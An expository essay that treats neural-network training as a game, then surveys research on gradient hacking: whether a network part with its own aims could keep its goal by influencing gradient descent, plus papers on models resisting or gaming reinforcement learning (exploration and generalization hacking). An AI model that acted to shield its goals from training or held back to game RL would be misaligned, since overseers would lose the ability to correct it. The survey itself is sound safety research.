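Training can be described as a game even when no player has a reason to shirk. In *Deep Learning Games* (2016), Schuurmans and Zinkevich imagine a player at each unit who chooses the weights on its incoming connections. These players all receive the same payoff, which is higher when the network's loss is lower. The game also needs players who do no productive work but choose straight lines that lie on or below the curves describing the loss and each unit's response. Their best choices are the lines that touch the curves at the network's current values, so the slopes of these lines are the derivatives backpropagation uses.

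Assuming that each unit's response is smooth and convex, Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that the Nash equilibria of this game match the points where the gradient is zero or, if the weights have limits, where only a change beyond those limits would help. In the example with two weights, having both at 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can lower the loss alone, although they share that goal and the right joint change would achieve it. Schuurmans and Zinkevich expect training to end almost always at a local optimum rather than at a point like this one.

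They also had each unit learn by regret matching, a game theory method that favours choices that would have done better in the past. On handwritten digits, the resulting networks made fewer test errors than networks trained by standard methods. In one network, the method set 32, 26 and 63 per cent of the weights in the three layers to zero, and the network works well without them.

Modules' objectives can conflict if the modules have different losses, but adding a separate loss for each module does not always cause a conflict. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) describes methods that give each encoder its own loss in addition to the joint loss. If each encoder still receives the full gradient of the joint loss, the encoders all minimise the same total loss, as they do with weight decay. The joint loss and an encoder's own loss can favour different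 weights, but training balances them within that shared objective.

A real conflict arises when a module's loss leaves out part of its effect on the others. Suppose w₁ and w₂ belong to separate modules and, as with Ada and Ben under equal shares, the designer gives each module half the loss from the prediction error plus the full penalty on its own weight. Training then settles at an output of 10 instead of 11, and the total loss rises from 11.5 to 12.

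The optimiser can still read and set both weights, so no action is hidden in this case. Backpropagation could have computed each weight's full marginal effect. The designer can bring the output back to 11 by training both modules on the whole loss.

### Parts with aims of their own

Millions of weights together can make up a system that plans, even though a single weight has no aims. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* raises the possibility that a trained network could pursue a goal different from what its designers intended and deliberately influence how gradient descent changes it. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the most intuitive version, in which the agent with this goal is only one part of a larger network. Such a part would have private aims and respond to incentives, so the argument about single weights would not apply to it.

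The case for taking this seriously is that such a part, if it cared about the future, would usually want to keep its goal. It would also have some influence over training, because its behaviour affects the loss from which the optimiser calculates the next change. But it would have to know that it was in training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects certain kinds of advanced AI to know this by default unless developers work to prevent it.

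A part of a network that contains information about training may still be unable to prevent training from changing it. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight, including those inside the part. If the part makes the network's answers worse, gradient descent changes the weights that produce this behaviour and those connecting the part to the rest of the network. The part cannot exchange good performance later for being left unchanged now, because gradient descent has no mechanism for making or recording such an exchange.

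A Conjecture post concludes that gradient hacking is probably impossible for an ideal version of gradient descent that learns from a fixed set of examples. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the post acknowledges that failing to construct an example may reflect a lack of imagination. Carlsmith also considers this kind of self-protection quite difficult in general.

Attempts to build examples have not settled the question. One reader of Hubinger's post tried, without trying very hard, to give a small network a mistake that would survive further training, but the training corrected it. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a longer discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* says there is still no convincing empirical evidence of gradient hacking, and argues that it would be hard for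 current models to resist training on examples with known correct answers.

The argument that parts of a network cannot shirk is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions determine what it learns from next. Backpropagation provides no evidence about actions the model never took, just as it provides none about unused experts. Access to every weight does not let the optimiser determine what the model would have done if it had tried.

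*Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models specially trained to hold back can resist reinforcement learning, but that today's most capable models do not attempt this on their own. Xiao and Phuong, in *Generalization Hacking* (2026), also argue that models can game reinforcement learning. Both papers concern whole models, and neither shows one part of a network working against the rest.

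A 2026 post, *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking*, suggests that Anthropic's model influenced its own training for the better, but concedes that it probably didn't do so on purpose under ordinary training conditions. Without that intention, the model's habits may still have affected what it learned, but this would not be gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense.
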